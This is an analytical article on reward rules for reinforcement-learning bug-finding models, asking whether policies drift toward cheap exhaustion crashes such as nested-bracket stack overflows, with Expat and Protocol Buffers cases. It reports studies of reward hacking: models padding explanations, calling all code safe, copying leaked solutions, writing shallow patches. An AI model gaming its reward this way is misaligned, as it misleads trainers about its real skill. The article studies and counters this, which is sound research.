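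This is an expert's account, and he gives no counts or training curves to support it. His company, Bugcrowd, supplies AI developers with up to 10,000 training environments a month, so it stands to gain if simpler ones don't work. He also doesn't say that the easiest bug is usually exhaustion, and it could be a shallow buffer overflow. But where a parser recurses without a limit, nested brackets are likely to be the easiest way to crash it, and his account implies that the model would keep submitting them.

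The obvious fix is to tell the model which bug to find, for instance by giving it the stack trace of a known crash. But according to Brumley, the model then needs to read little more than one function and gets no practice at searching a whole program.

In his alternative, the "audit task", the model looks for all the vulnerabilities in a program and may submit many inputs. The grader works out which inputs trigger distinct bugs and adds any genuine new ones to its list of bugs. It then multiplies recall, the share of the list that the model found, by precision, the share of its submissions that were valid. If a program has four bugs and the model submits one working input, it scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. Finding all four without a false submission scores 1.

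The audit task gives the model a reason to keep looking after finding the easiest bug. But if one of the four bugs is a timeout, it still earns a quarter of the full score, and for a program with ten slow paths and one buffer overflow, the task would mostly reward finding slow paths. The grader also separates bugs by their stack traces, which are unreliable for exhaustion bugs.

### Drift in other training runs

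In several studies of a related task, judging whether code is vulnerable, models moved toward easier answers. In *VULPO* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model earned reward for correct verdicts. One version of the reward also required the right CWE class for vulnerable code, and naming the class is much harder than recognising safe code. The model learned to call everything safe and ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. *From SFT to RL* (2026) reports the same collapse, and steadier training when rewards also assessed the model's reasoning. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) mentions "lazy behavior" that a model learned from flaws in its reward.

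These models moved toward the answer that succeeded more often, as the illustrative model predicts. But answering "safe" takes no skill because the answer is always the same, whereas even a bracket file has to suit the program.

The padding experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues is a closer match. In another version of their reward, the model scored well if the features it cited were enough to determine the decision, and citing extra features never lowered the score. Within the first third of training, the model was visibly padding its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The training reward reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Quality also fell in all ten replication runs, although in three of them the drop was within two standard errors of zero.

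*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found no drift toward wrong programs that pass weak tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks under two rewards, keeping the tasks, random seeds and compute the same. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs pass. The other added about a hundred tests per task. Under the original tests, the share of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps, and the two versions finished 0.2 percentage points apart on unseen tasks. The share stayed flat in one other model family and fell in another. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before training, so training seems to have kept these errors without teaching the models to look for more.

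One flawed reward changed the model's behaviour and the other did not, probably because padding works on every task, whereas each wrong program in Zhang's experiment passed through a gap in the tests for that task. The model couldn't see those gaps and had no general way of aiming for them. If this explanation is right, drift toward exhaustion depends heavily on how well exhaustion templates transfer between targets. A bracket file is less universal than padding, since it fails to crash many parsers, but a model with access to the harness can try it in seconds and move on to an inflated length field if it fails. Exhaustion therefore looks more like padding than like Zhang's wrong programs, though if the templates transfer badly, Zhang's result would be the better guide.

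Both experiments used small models and short runs. Zhang makes no claims about what happens after 400 steps. In the illustrative model, a policy that rarely tries exhaustion at first can take hundreds of updates to change noticeably.

### Rewarding coverage instead

A trainer could also avoid the problem by rewarding inputs for the code they reach instead of for crashes. Two systems have applied this idea from coverage-guided fuzzing to language models.

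An early one came from Eom, Jeong and Kwon (2024), in *CovRL*, who trained a model of 220 million parameters to alter JavaScript programs for testing JavaScript engines. An altered program earns −1 if it has a syntax error and −0.5 if it fails with a semantic error, such as a value of the wrong type or outside the permitted range. If it runs, it earns between 0.5 and 1, depending on which parts of the engine's code it reaches. Each location in that code has a weight

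$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\,\log\!\left(\frac{N}{1+d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of saved programs that reach the location, $N$ is the total coverage so far and $M$ is the size of the map that records it. With $N = 10{,}000$, a location that nine programs reach has three times the weight of one that 999 programs reach.

A location counts once per program, so a loop that runs a billion times adds no more reward than one that runs once. Some kinds of exhaustion lower the reward. In V8, for example, runaway recursion normally raises a range error, which falls in the −0.5 group.

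Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Fuzz*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model more specific goals. Each training question shows the model an input, the code that the input runs through, and a branch, which is a point where the program tests a condition and goes one of two ways. The model has to write an input that sends the program the other way. The reward is:

| What the new input does | Reward |
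|---|---|
| Sends the program the other way at the branch | 2 |
| Reaches the branch with the same outcome as before | 1 |
| Doesn't reach the function that contains the branch | the share of the original sequence of functions that it follows before diverging |
| Is a copy of the original input | 0.1 |

If the original input passed through four functions on the way to the branch and the new input follows the first three, the new input earns 0.75. The last row is meant to prevent reward hacking, because a copied input always reaches the branch and would otherwise earn 1 for no work. A bracket file that crashes the parser on the way to the branch usually earns less than 1, and the crash doesn't add to the reward.

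After training, the model answered 50 per cent of the test questions on its first try, up from 8 per cent. When used in a fuzzer, it found 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities, while the same model without the training found one.

So neither reward gives a policy much reason to drift toward exhaustion. But an input can reach a vulnerable line without triggering the bug. If the program that requests nine bytes and copies ten instead let the input set how many bytes to copy, an input that copied eight would run the same line and earn the same coverage reward without overflowing anything. Both systems compensate by generating inputs for a day or a week at a time, until some happen to have the value that triggers the bug. A model that must submit one working proof-of-concept input has to find that value itself, and a coverage reward doesn't train it to do that.

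Exhaustion crashes also occur when nobody rewards them. Of the 48 bugs that Eom and colleagues list, five are labelled out of memory and six stack overflow, together 23 per cent. The six are probably stack exhaustion, because the list names buffer overflows separately. A trainer who rewarded crashes and found that 23 per cent were exhaustion would therefore have no evidence of drift unless the share had grown during training.

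### The missing measurement

There appear to be no published data on how the mix of crash types changes while a bug-finding model is trained, so the drift is inferred from the four premises and from training on other tasks.

The log needed is simple, and teams that train coding agents have published parts of something similar. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run, models copied leaked reference solutions in 12.33 per cent of all attempts on one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84 per cent of the attempts that earned reward. Attempts that copied therefore earned reward about three and a half times as often as the average attempt. In the illustrative model, the corresponding figures for exhaustion at the start of training are 20 and 75 per cent. Recording both figures at every stage of a run would show whether exhaustion's share was growing.

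Zhang's design would suit the experiment well. A trainer would start two runs from the same model, with the same target programs, random seeds and compute. One run would reward any crash, and the other would reward only memory-safety crashes. Before training, the model would attempt each program about 16 times to measure how often it tries exhaustion and how often each kind of attempt succeeds. These rates had to be invented for the illustrative model.

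Both runs would then log the type of every crash, whether or not it earned reward. Identifying the type would require the sanitizer's full report and a rerun of each input under much higher limits, because file prefixes and exit codes alone would miss cases such as a null dereference that follows a failed allocation. With 1,000 attempts at each checkpoint, a share of 20 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, or somewhat more because attempts at the same program tend to be alike. A rise to 30 per cent would be easy to see.

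If the share of exhaustion crashes rose in the any-crash run and not in the other, the drift would be real. To tell whether it did any harm, the trainer would also have to count memory-safety crashes per 100 attempts on programs not used in either run. The model from the any-crash run might find just as many, in which case the extra exhaustion crashes would have wasted some compute without making the model worse at finding memory-safety crashes.

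## Reward rules that admit or exclude exhaustion crashes

Trainers have to choose a reward rule before anyone has measured the drift. Four published systems each use a different rule for which exhaustion crashes count. Xiaomi used its rule to train a model. The other three systems only evaluate finished models, so we can only infer how their rules would affect a model during training.

### Any crash

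FuzzingBrain-Bench accepts the widest range of crashes. Its prompt lists oversized allocations, OOMs and hangs as valid vulnerabilities, alongside buffer overflows. Sheng and colleagues first planned to have models trigger one known bug per challenge, but widened the rule after seeing that models often found other bugs. They also keep only the vulnerable version of each project, so the grading doesn't depend on whether the developers' patch was complete.

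The 77 challenges come from 43 projects, mostly in C and C++, with nine challenges in Java. Memory-safety bugs account for 45 challenges, and exhaustion, mostly from oversized allocations, accounts for 12. The other 20 are uncaught exceptions, failed assertions, undefined behaviour and memory leaks.

A model gets the source code, 100 turns and 30 minutes. It can run shell commands, but it reaches the instrumented harness only through a tool that tests one file at a time, because Sheng and colleagues didn't want a model to raise its score by fuzzing. To count, a file must pass the three-run check with a new signature, and the crash must not be inside the harness's own code. The final score is

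$$\sum_{c=1}^{77} \min(3, s_c)\, D_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the number of distinct signatures on challenge $c$ and $D_c$ is a difficulty weight from 1 to 5, based on how the three tested models did on that challenge.

| Model | Challenges crashed | Score (maximum 579) | Rise in score without the cap of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | 31% |
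| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | 12% |

No model crashed the remaining 13 challenges. Opus found 11 signatures on one challenge where the other two models found none, so the cap makes a real difference.

These results don't show how much of the success was exhaustion, because Sheng and colleagues don't break down the models' crashes by class. A challenge's class also describes only the bug it was built from, and a model can crash the program in some other way. Of the 77 challenges, 45 were built from memory-safety bugs, so Opus, which crashed 60, must have crashed at least 15 of the other 32. But all 15 could be among the 20 built from exceptions, assertions or similar bugs, so the totals don't show how much was exhaustion either. The benchmark saves every submitted file by default, so anyone who runs it could sort the crashes by type without paying to run the model again.

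As a training reward, this rule would give an out-of-memory crash the same score as a heap buffer overflow. The three-run check would remove borderline timeouts and some stack exhaustion, as it did with the ImageMagick file, but it would not remove a crash caused by a 12-byte header that makes the program request 4 GB.

### Exclusion by outcome

The simplest way to exclude exhaustion crashes is to check how the run ended. The server in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* does this to count real crashes reliably in an experiment on defence, rather than to train a model. Researchers added decoys, harmless code that looked vulnerable, to 33 open-source projects. Five models then searched those projects for bugs, and the decoys reduced the number of real crashes the models found by 39 to 60 per cent.

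The server counts sanitizer reports, segmentation faults and aborts, but not runs that only time out, are killed or leak memory. The agent learns only whether its file counted and how many distinct crashes it has found so far.

This rule excludes endless loops, slow parsers and most out-of-memory failures. As worded, it doesn't exclude stack exhaustion, which ends in an AddressSanitizer report or at least a segmentation fault. The agent's instructions specify memory-safety defects, but the server has no check to enforce this.

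Some memory exhaustion also earns reward. A program may call `abort` when an allocation fails, and that abort counts. An inflated eight-byte length field can earn full reward because AddressSanitizer reports it, while a four-byte one normally ends as a libFuzzer OOM and earns nothing. A policy in training could learn to look for eight-byte length fields without getting better at finding memory-safety bugs.

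A trainer could close most of these gaps by rejecting `stack-overflow` and `allocation-size-too-big` reports by name. Null dereferences after a failed allocation would still pass the filter unless the oracle also searched the output for the allocator's earlier warning.

The gap for stack exhaustion matters because checking a suspected bug takes a lot of time. In 300 runs with Qwen3.8-Flash, the same researchers found that the agent spent about 74 per cent of its time checking hypotheses and 7 per cent forming them. It abandoned 63 per cent of the checks it started. A bracket file takes only one submission to check, so trying it before anything harder is a good use of a model's fixed budget.

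Filtering by outcome can also discard a real memory-safety bug. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a program that reads a signed length without checking whether it is negative. In the 32-bit build, the known input for this bug uses a length of $-2^{31}$, which becomes a request for 2 GiB and ends in an out-of-memory (OOM) crash. An input from Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 used −805,306,368 instead. The allocation failed again, but the program continued and tried to copy a negative number of bytes, which AddressSanitizer reports as a memory error. The same missing check causes both crashes, but a rule that excludes OOMs would reward only GLM-5.3's input.

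The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and patch bugs, would be a useful precedent, but how it treated timeouts and OOMs is an open question here. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) says that cybersecurity competitions use sanitizers to detect vulnerabilities, and cites DARPA, which ran the contest, but this doesn't establish how crashes were scored. If the judges accepted only sanitizer reports, stack exhaustion would have scored, but a timeout reported by libFuzzer would not.

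### Comparison with a patched build

CyberGym's test needs no list of crash types. Wang and colleagues built 1,507 tasks from memory-safety bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects. An agent gets a short description of the bug and the source code from before the fix, and writes an input. The grader runs that input on builds from before and after the fix. The input succeeds if it causes a sanitizer crash in the old build and none in the new one.

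Wang and colleagues use the test only for evaluation. Their best result in 2025 came from GPT-5, which passed 22 per cent of a 300-task subset. In the run that Ding and Wu examined a year later, GLM-5.3 passed 85.3 per cent of all 1,507 tasks.

Generic exhaustion usually fails this test because the two builds are nearly identical. The median patch changes seven lines in one file. Suppose the patch adds a bounds check to an image decoder, and the program also has a metadata parser that recurses without a limit. A file of 100,000 brackets exhausts the stack in both the old and new builds because the patch didn't change the metadata parser, so the model earns nothing. The same reasoning applies to a null dereference after a failed allocation, which is hard to recognise from its report.

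#### Timeouts and OOMs

The scoring in GLM-5.3's run relied on each run's exit status. Zero means a normal exit and 300 means a timeout, and the scoring treats both as "no crash":

$$S = \mathbf{1}[e_V \notin \{0, 300\}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[e_F \in \{0, 300\}]$$

Here $e_V$ is the status on the vulnerable build, $e_F$ is the status on the fixed build, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input that times out on the vulnerable build therefore earns no reward, but an input that crashes the vulnerable build and times out on the fixed build passes.

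libFuzzer exits with status 71 on an out-of-memory error (OOM), which this formula counts as a crash even though no sanitizer reported one. Ding and Wu found 15 final inputs that crashed the vulnerable build without a valid sanitizer report, mostly through failed assertions and OOMs. Ten of the 15 passed, out of 1,286 passes. Accepted OOMs were therefore rare in this run, though the agent knew which bug to look for and had little reason to try a generic crash. The ten don't include stack exhaustion that AddressSanitizer reported.

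A flaky OOM can pass by luck. Suppose an input's memory use varies, and in either build it exceeds the limit with probability $p$. It passes if it fails on the old build and survives on the new one, which has probability

$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, a group of 16 training attempts that all submitted this file would earn four rewards on average. Running each build three times and requiring all three of its runs to agree lowers each attempt's chance of a reward from one in four to one in 64.

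#### Unrelated fixes and incomplete patches

The test is also reliable only if the target bug is the only relevant difference between the builds. In a task on the font library HarfBuzz, the target was a heap buffer overflow in the code for one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input crashed a different parser. The input passed because the newer build included an unrelated fix for that parser. Ding and Wu traced 89 of the 1,286 passes to a bug other than the target. If the newer build had also included a depth limit, a bracket file would have passed in the same way.

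An incomplete patch causes the opposite error, because a correct input crashes both builds. Ding and Wu found 178 tasks in which the patch misses part of the target bug. In 89 the new check is too weak, in 44 the developers fixed one copy of duplicated code but not another, and in 45 they fixed one branch of a function but not a similar one. The patch for rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images, checks for the end of a row when handling red and blue pixels but not green ones. GLM-5.3's input crashed the old build at the right place and the new build in the same function, so it received no reward.

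Ding and Wu judged that 20 inputs in total triggered the target bug but failed because they crashed both builds. With the 89 wrong passes, that makes 109 misleading verdicts among the 1,435 inputs that crashed the vulnerable build, or 7.6 per cent. The figure is approximate because a language model made many of these judgements and no one has checked them independently.

Incomplete patches may be a bigger problem for recursion bugs. A developer can add a depth counter to the function that parses arrays but forget the one that parses objects, much as Google's developers overlooked one path in Protocol Buffers. A depth limit can also be too high for the instrumented build. In the earlier bracket example, a limit of 20,000 levels would protect the ordinary build but not the instrumented one, and the grader would reject a correct input.

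Wang and colleagues' test rejects any input that crashes the patched build, so it gives no credit for unpatched bugs. They collected 759 such inputs, and 35 still crashed the latest version of the program. After removing duplicates, they had nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. Used as a training reward, the test would have taught the models to avoid whatever led them to these vulnerabilities.

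### Match of fault type and location

Xiaomi's team also trained on reproducing known OSS-Fuzz bugs, but rejected the patched-build test. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that the test rejects correct inputs when the patch is incomplete, and that changes between the builds that are unrelated to the bug alter its verdicts. Ding and Wu's audit, published later, supports both complaints. The team wanted an accurate check that gave the same answer every time and used little compute, which also ruled out a language model as judge.

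Their reward checks a model's crash against two strings from the known bug's original sanitizer report: the fault type, such as `heap-buffer-overflow`, and the topmost function in the stack trace that belongs to the project. The model's input earns the reward only if its crash matches both. The task description comes from the same report and tells the model which type of crash to cause and in which function. The model also gets the compiled harness, so it can run the program in a debugger and inspect memory.

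*MiMo-V2.6* reports that complex C and C++ projects have dozens of reachable crash paths, so triggering a crash is not the hard part. This is relevant evidence for the drift argument because the team has trained a model on these tasks at scale. The paper doesn't report how many of these paths lead to resource exhaustion, but it suggests that a reward for any crash would have been much easier to earn.

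If the target is a heap buffer overflow, a bracket file fails the match because its fault type is `stack-overflow`. A timeout or an OOM from libFuzzer fails because it comes with no sanitizer report to compare. The rule therefore excludes generic exhaustion without a separate check for it.

Matching works poorly when stack exhaustion is the target. If each of the four functions in ImageMagick's repeating cycle is equally likely to be on top of the stack, a correct input matches the recorded crash only one time in four. In a group of 16 correct attempts, about four would earn the reward, and training would favour them over 12 equally good ones. Comparing the whole cycle of functions would be fairer.

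Memory-safety bugs have a milder version of this problem, because one defect can crash a program in several places. Ding and Wu judged that 1,187 of GLM-5.3's passing inputs had triggered the target, but only 782 of those matched the original report on fault type and the top three functions. The other 405, about a third, required closer inspection of the code. Xiaomi's rule should reject a smaller share of correct inputs, since it compares one function instead of three and the model is given that function in advance.

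#### Real bugs that earn nothing

The main drawback of matching is that a model earns no reward for a real bug that the trainer didn't have in mind. Sheng and colleagues make this objection to every benchmark with a predefined target. How much it matters depends on the model's task.

GLM-5.3 was given a description of the bug it was meant to reproduce, but 213 of its 1,435 crashing inputs (15 per cent) triggered something else. Models without a description miss the intended bug far more often. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a project and its build environment, and asked them to find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it and patch the code. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9 per cent of 920 tasks, but its patch stopped the known bug on only 22.2 per cent. About two thirds of its successes therefore involved a different bug. The share was between 50 and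 60 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A reward that requires a match would turn most of those successes into failures. Such a reward suits practice at reproducing a named bug, but it is open to Brumley's objection to naming the target.

### Five inputs under four rules

The table compares the rules on a program whose known target is a heap buffer overflow, with a patch that fixes only that bug. The harness runs on 64-bit Linux with AddressSanitizer, libFuzzer's default memory limit and a 25-second time limit. In the last row, the target is instead a missing depth limit in a recursive parser, and the patch adds that limit.

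| Input | Any crash | Exclusion by outcome | Patched build | Fault type and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap buffer overflow (the target) | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| 100,000 nested brackets | Reward, if three runs agree | Reward | Nothing: both builds crash | Nothing: wrong fault type |
| Length field that requests 4 GB | Reward | Nothing: no sanitizer report | Nothing: both builds crash | Nothing: no report to match |
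| Quadratic input that needs 30 seconds | Reward, if three runs agree | Nothing: timeout | Nothing: a timeout isn't a crash | Nothing: no report to match |
| Nested brackets, with the missing depth limit as the target | Reward, if three runs agree | Reward | Reward, if the patched build survives | Reward, if the stack runs out in the recorded function |

Exclusion by outcome gives the two rows with brackets the same verdict, because it depends only on the crash. The patched build separates them, because it makes the reward depend on whether somebody considered the missing depth limit worth fixing. A trainer can use it to reward bracket files only where unlimited recursion is the actual bug. CyberGym has no such tasks, because Wang and colleagues selected only memory-safety bugs, but the method would allow them.

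A small change would extend this to slow inputs. If a timeout on the old build counted as a failure, and only a normal exit on the new build counted as success, an input would earn the reward when the patch brought its running time under the limit. For example, an input that triggers quadratic running time would qualify if it took 30 seconds before the fix and a tenth of a second after it, but not if it took 30 seconds on both builds. Inputs close to the limit would need repeated runs, since a busy machine could push a 22-second run over the limit on one build and not the other.

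Rules that depend on a known target will eventually run out of tasks, though not soon, since *MiMo-V2.6* puts the number of confirmed OSS-Fuzz bugs in the tens of thousands. These rules also can't reward a model for finding something new, which is what a trainer ultimately wants. For open-ended search, the realistic options are to count any crash or to exclude some by outcome, possibly with one of the adjustments below. No published work appears to have tested any of these adjustments as a defence against exhaustion crashes in a bug-finding run.

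### Requiring a patch

A reward rule could borrow from Shi and colleagues' benchmark, which accepts any sanitizer crash if the model's own patch removes it and the project's existing tests still pass. Previously unknown bugs can count because no reference patch is needed. A model that submitted only a bracket file would earn nothing, because it would also have to find the recursive function and limit its depth.

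Requiring a patch that passes the tests is probably too easy to be much of a deterrent. GPT-5.4 produced a crashing input on 67.9 per cent of tasks and completed all the steps on 65.9 per cent, so it failed at the patch or the tests for only about 3 per cent of its crashes. Opus 4.6 failed for about 5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about 8 per cent. Shi and colleagues also saw some shallow patches, which add a guard where the sanitizer reported the crash without fixing the underlying defect. A shallow patch for an exhaustion crash might reject every file above a certain size, and the tests would catch that only if they included a large file.

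Still, a model that adds depth counters has learned something useful about the program, which can't be said of one that only writes brackets.

### A smaller payment

A trainer could give a reward of 1 for a memory-safety crash and a smaller reward $\lambda$ for an exhaustion crash. A weak model that almost never triggers a memory error could then still get some reward.

With the success rates of the earlier illustrative model, 60 per cent for exhaustion and 5 per cent for memory-safety bugs, the push toward exhaustion becomes

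$$p(1-p)(0.6\lambda - 0.05).$$

The drift toward exhaustion crashes is positive whenever $\lambda$ is above $0.05/0.6$, or about 0.083. Halving the reward for these crashes would therefore slow the drift without stopping it, while a reward of 0.05 would reverse it.

The safe amount depends on the ratio of the two success rates, which varies between programs and changes during training. If memory-safety attempts succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, the threshold would drop to about 0.008. The extra reward therefore has to be smallest for models that rarely succeed at memory-safety attempts, although those are the models it would help most.

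A common refinement of the training method would undo the discount entirely in some groups. Many implementations divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of 16 attempts cause exhaustion, the other 14 fail, and nobody triggers a memory error. The average reward is $0.125\lambda$ and the standard deviation is about $0.331\lambda$, so a successful attempt gets an advantage of

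$$\frac{\lambda - 0.125\lambda}{0.331\lambda} \approx 2.65.$$

Because $\lambda$ cancels, a reward of 0.01 has the same effect in this group as a reward of 1. With the hypothetical success rates, nearly half of all groups would initially have exhaustion as their only success.

Giving exhaustion crashes a smaller reward works when the group also contains a memory error. If one attempt triggers a memory error and earns 1, two cause exhaustion and earn 0.05 each, and 13 fail and earn nothing, the average is about 0.069, so training discourages the exhaustion attempts because they score below average. A trainer who uses a smaller reward should leave out the division by the standard deviation, and could reduce the reward to zero once memory-safety crashes are common enough to learn from.

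### A limit on input size

A generous limit on the size of submitted files excludes few useful inputs. The known inputs for Shi and colleagues' 920 tasks have a median length of 523 bytes, and the longest is exactly 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes), so a 1 MiB limit would exclude none of them.

Under a 2 GB memory limit, a file of at most 1 MiB can cause an OOM only if its amplification, the memory used per byte of input, is above about 2,000. The size cap therefore rules out long lists of numbers. It also rules out gzip data, which expands by a factor of about a thousand, unless the program keeps several copies of the result. It doesn't rule out a 12-byte header, an XML file with nested entities or a zero-length chunk that causes an endless loop.

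The same cap gives little protection against stack overflow, because the stack is much smaller than the memory limit. A 1 MiB file can overflow an 8 MiB stack if the parser uses just eight bytes of stack per byte of input. In lovasoa's table, the three libraries that crashed with a segmentation fault all did so on files of about 210 KB or less.

A tighter limit would block more of these files but would also exclude real bugs. Where the target is known, the trainer could set the limit per task, for example at ten times the length of the known input. At the median that is about 5 KB, which is too short to hold the roughly 10,900 brackets needed to exhaust the stack of the instrumented parser with 768-byte frames. Open-ended search has no known input to base a limit on.

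### Another run with higher limits

An oracle could also rerun each exhaustion crash with, say, ten times the memory, time and stack, and give a reward only if the program still fails. The quadratic input that takes 30 seconds would finish within the new 250-second limit and earn nothing, while a program stuck in an endless loop would still time out and earn the reward.

On its own, this check is easy to defeat. If 20,000 brackets do not overflow the larger stack, the model can write 20 million. The check works much better with a limit on file size. If files are at most 1 MiB and each bracket uses 768 bytes of stack, the parser can never need more than 768 MiB, so a rerun with a 1 GiB stack would let it finish however the model arranged the brackets. Infinite recursion, as in the DNS decoder that followed pointers in a circle, would still exhaust the larger stack.

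Together, the two checks would remove crashes in which resource use grows in proportion to the input, provided the limits are high enough for the parser. Crashes from endless loops, endless recursion and work that grows steeply with input length would remain, and these are more likely to be defects a developer would want to fix. The quadratic parser from earlier would exceed even the longer time limit on a file of a million bytes.

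Raising the limits separates bounded from unbounded resource use, but it doesn't reliably separate harmless inputs from dangerous ones. The 12-byte header's 4 GB request, for example, would succeed under a 20 GB limit and earn no reward, although an attacker who could send thousands of such headers to a server might do real damage.

Reruns also take time. If 1,000 attempts in a training step timed out, rerunning each for up to 250 seconds would use as much as 69 hours of machine time. Spread over 1,000 machines, that adds about four minutes to the step. A trainer could reduce this time by rerunning only a random sample of the timeouts and giving no reward for the rest, but this would make the reward noisier.

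## What excluding exhaustion costs in missed denial-of-service vulnerabilities

Any rule that withholds reward from exhaustion crashes also withholds it from some real denial-of-service vulnerabilities. How many depends on which exhaustion crashes count as vulnerabilities.

### Four conditions for a vulnerability

As a working test, exhaustion is a vulnerability when four conditions hold: an attacker controls the input, the program uses far more resources to process the input than the attacker needs to create and send it, the program handles such input in ordinary use, and people other than the attacker lose service. A crash that doesn't meet all four conditions may still be a bug worth fixing.

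Whether an attacker controls the input can be hard to judge. Challande and Swain found a recursive parser in Elasticsearch that deep nesting could crash in theory, but it reads only data from trusted sources inside the cluster. They don't consider the Jenkins crash a vulnerability either, because anyone who can change a build server's environment probably has more useful attacks available than crashing it.

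For disproportionate cost, the developers of Expat, a widely used XML parser written in C, have put a number on the idea. Their documentation, in AlmaLinux's copy, measures amplification in memory, counting only the bytes read from the main document. According to the change log that FreeBSD reproduces, Expat tolerates any ratio until it has allocated 64 MiB, and then rejects a document whose ratio exceeds 100. A document of $n$ bytes may therefore use up to

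$$\max(64\text{ MiB},\; 100\,n).$$

Without the 64 MiB allowance, Expat would reject a 50-byte document that needs 10 KB, although it harms nobody.

The ratio works badly for stack exhaustion. The Protocol Buffers message that Challande and Swain used is five million bytes long, and a Java thread typically has a stack of about 1 MB, so the input is larger than the resource it exhausts. An attacker can still very easily send five megabytes to crash a server.

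Ordinary use is also hard to define. A harness that called the path-handling function in the Java library Jackson directly would report a crash on `/a` repeated ten thousand times. Jackson's maintainer says attackers shouldn't be able to reach that function, though the project fixed the crash. People can also wrongly dismiss a flaw. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* notes that flaws in the code that writes media files look unimportant to a regular user, but thumbnail generators and cloud conversion services run that code in the background.

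The test harness can create a weakness. Expat mixes a secret random value, called a salt, into its hash tables so that attackers can't predict which keys will collide. If a harness fixes the salt to make runs repeatable, a model can calculate colliding keys and write a file that causes a timeout. The same file would be harmless against a parser whose salt the attacker doesn't know.

Whether a crash denies service to other people depends on how the program is deployed. When the Rust compiler crashes on a long sum, the programmer can run it again on a simpler program. A website that compiles visitors' code is more exposed, but if it starts a new process for each visitor, attackers crash only their own compilation. CIRCL's *GHSA-R7CG-QJJM-XHQQ* (2026), a copy of the advisory for the GraphQL parser that crashed on a 74 KB nested query, covers several deployments. The crash ends the whole PHP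 process. Under the process manager FPM, a worker handles one request at a time, and FPM replaces it when it dies. A Swoole worker can have many requests in progress, and all of them fail when it crashes. The advisory gives the flaw a single severity score, 8.2 out of 10.

An oracle can measure only one of these conditions, resource use. A harness calls a library directly, so the run contains no attacker with limited access, no application that determines which functions are exposed, and no other users.

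### Three vulnerabilities in Expat

Recent Expat releases fixed one vulnerability each in recursion, memory and time, which makes it possible to compare reward rules on a single program.

Pipping (2025), in *Recursion kills*, tells the story of the first, CVE-2024-8176. Sebastian Pipping maintains Expat as an unpaid volunteer. In July 2022 Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reported that a long chain of XML entities, each defined by the one before, could exhaust the stack:

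```
<!ENTITY g0 ''>
<!ENTITY g1 '&g0;'>
<!ENTITY g2 '&g1;'>
```

Expat called itself once for every link in a chain of definitions. A chain of 23,000 links crashed one machine but not another. At about 30 bytes per definition, a file containing that chain is roughly 690 KB.

AddressSanitizer reports stack exhaustion, so a rule that counts every sanitizer report would reward this file. The file would earn nothing under a stricter rule that rejects `stack-overflow` reports by name, or under a 1 MiB size cap combined with a rerun on a 1 GiB stack. If the original crash happened on an 8 MiB stack, each link used about 365 bytes of it. The largest file allowed under the cap holds about 35,000 links and would need only 13 MB of stack, so the rerun would finish normally. Together, the cap and the rerun exclude crashes like this one, in which stack use grows in proportion to the input.

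Comparing crashes against a patched build would reward the entity chain if the patch fixed this flaw, but could miss it if the patch fixed a different one. In February 2022, five months before Horn's report, a contributor removed dangerous recursion from another part of Expat. In a task built from that fix, the entity chain would crash both the unpatched and patched builds and earn no reward.

Pipping (2025), in *libexpat 2.7.2 fixes CVE-2025-59375 (DoS, CWE-770)*, described the second vulnerability, CVE-2025-59375, as denial of service through heavy memory use "despite small parser input". Pipping's *Expat 2.7.2 released, includes security fixes* reports that a file of about 250 KiB made Expat allocate about 800 MiB, roughly 3,300 times the file's size.

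Under libFuzzer's default memory limit of 2,048 MB, that file would not crash an ordinary build. If the ratio of memory to file size held, a file of about 640 KiB would reach the limit, though a smaller one might reach it with a sanitizer's overhead. So even if every crash earned a reward, the published example could go unrewarded. An attacker could more easily send a server three copies at once, which would together need 2.4 GB of memory.

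A rule that excludes OOMs discards this bug at any file size. The patched-build test would reward a larger file if the grader counted the old build's OOM as a crash. The patched build rejects the document by returning an ordinary out-of-memory error code to the calling program. If the harness prints that code's message, a script that searches for "out of memory" could misclassify the fix as the bug.

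The third, CVE-2026-32777, is an infinite loop. According to Pipping's *Expat 2.8.0 released, includes security fixes*, ClusterFuzz found it, and Pipping and a colleague fixed it under a 90-day disclosure deadline. A rule that discards timeouts misses this vulnerability, as does CyberGym's scoring, which treats a timeout on the vulnerable build as no crash. FuzzingBrain-Bench accepts timeouts, but its three-run check may reject this one as unstable. A rerun with higher limits gives the right verdict in this case.

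### Two vulnerabilities in Protocol Buffers

Google's Java library for Protocol Buffers had a recursion flaw and a slow path. Challande and Swain described the recursion flaw, CVE-2024-7254, as affecting the lightweight version of the library. The published advisory, OSV's *GHSA-735f-pc8j-v9w8* (2024), also covers the full version.

It rates the flaw High, with 7.5 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 8.7 on version 4. An attacker can exploit it over a network without an account or any action by a user. The version 3.1 score is based on a high loss of availability and no loss of confidentiality or integrity. A flaw with the same access requirements that caused a high loss of all three would score 9.8.

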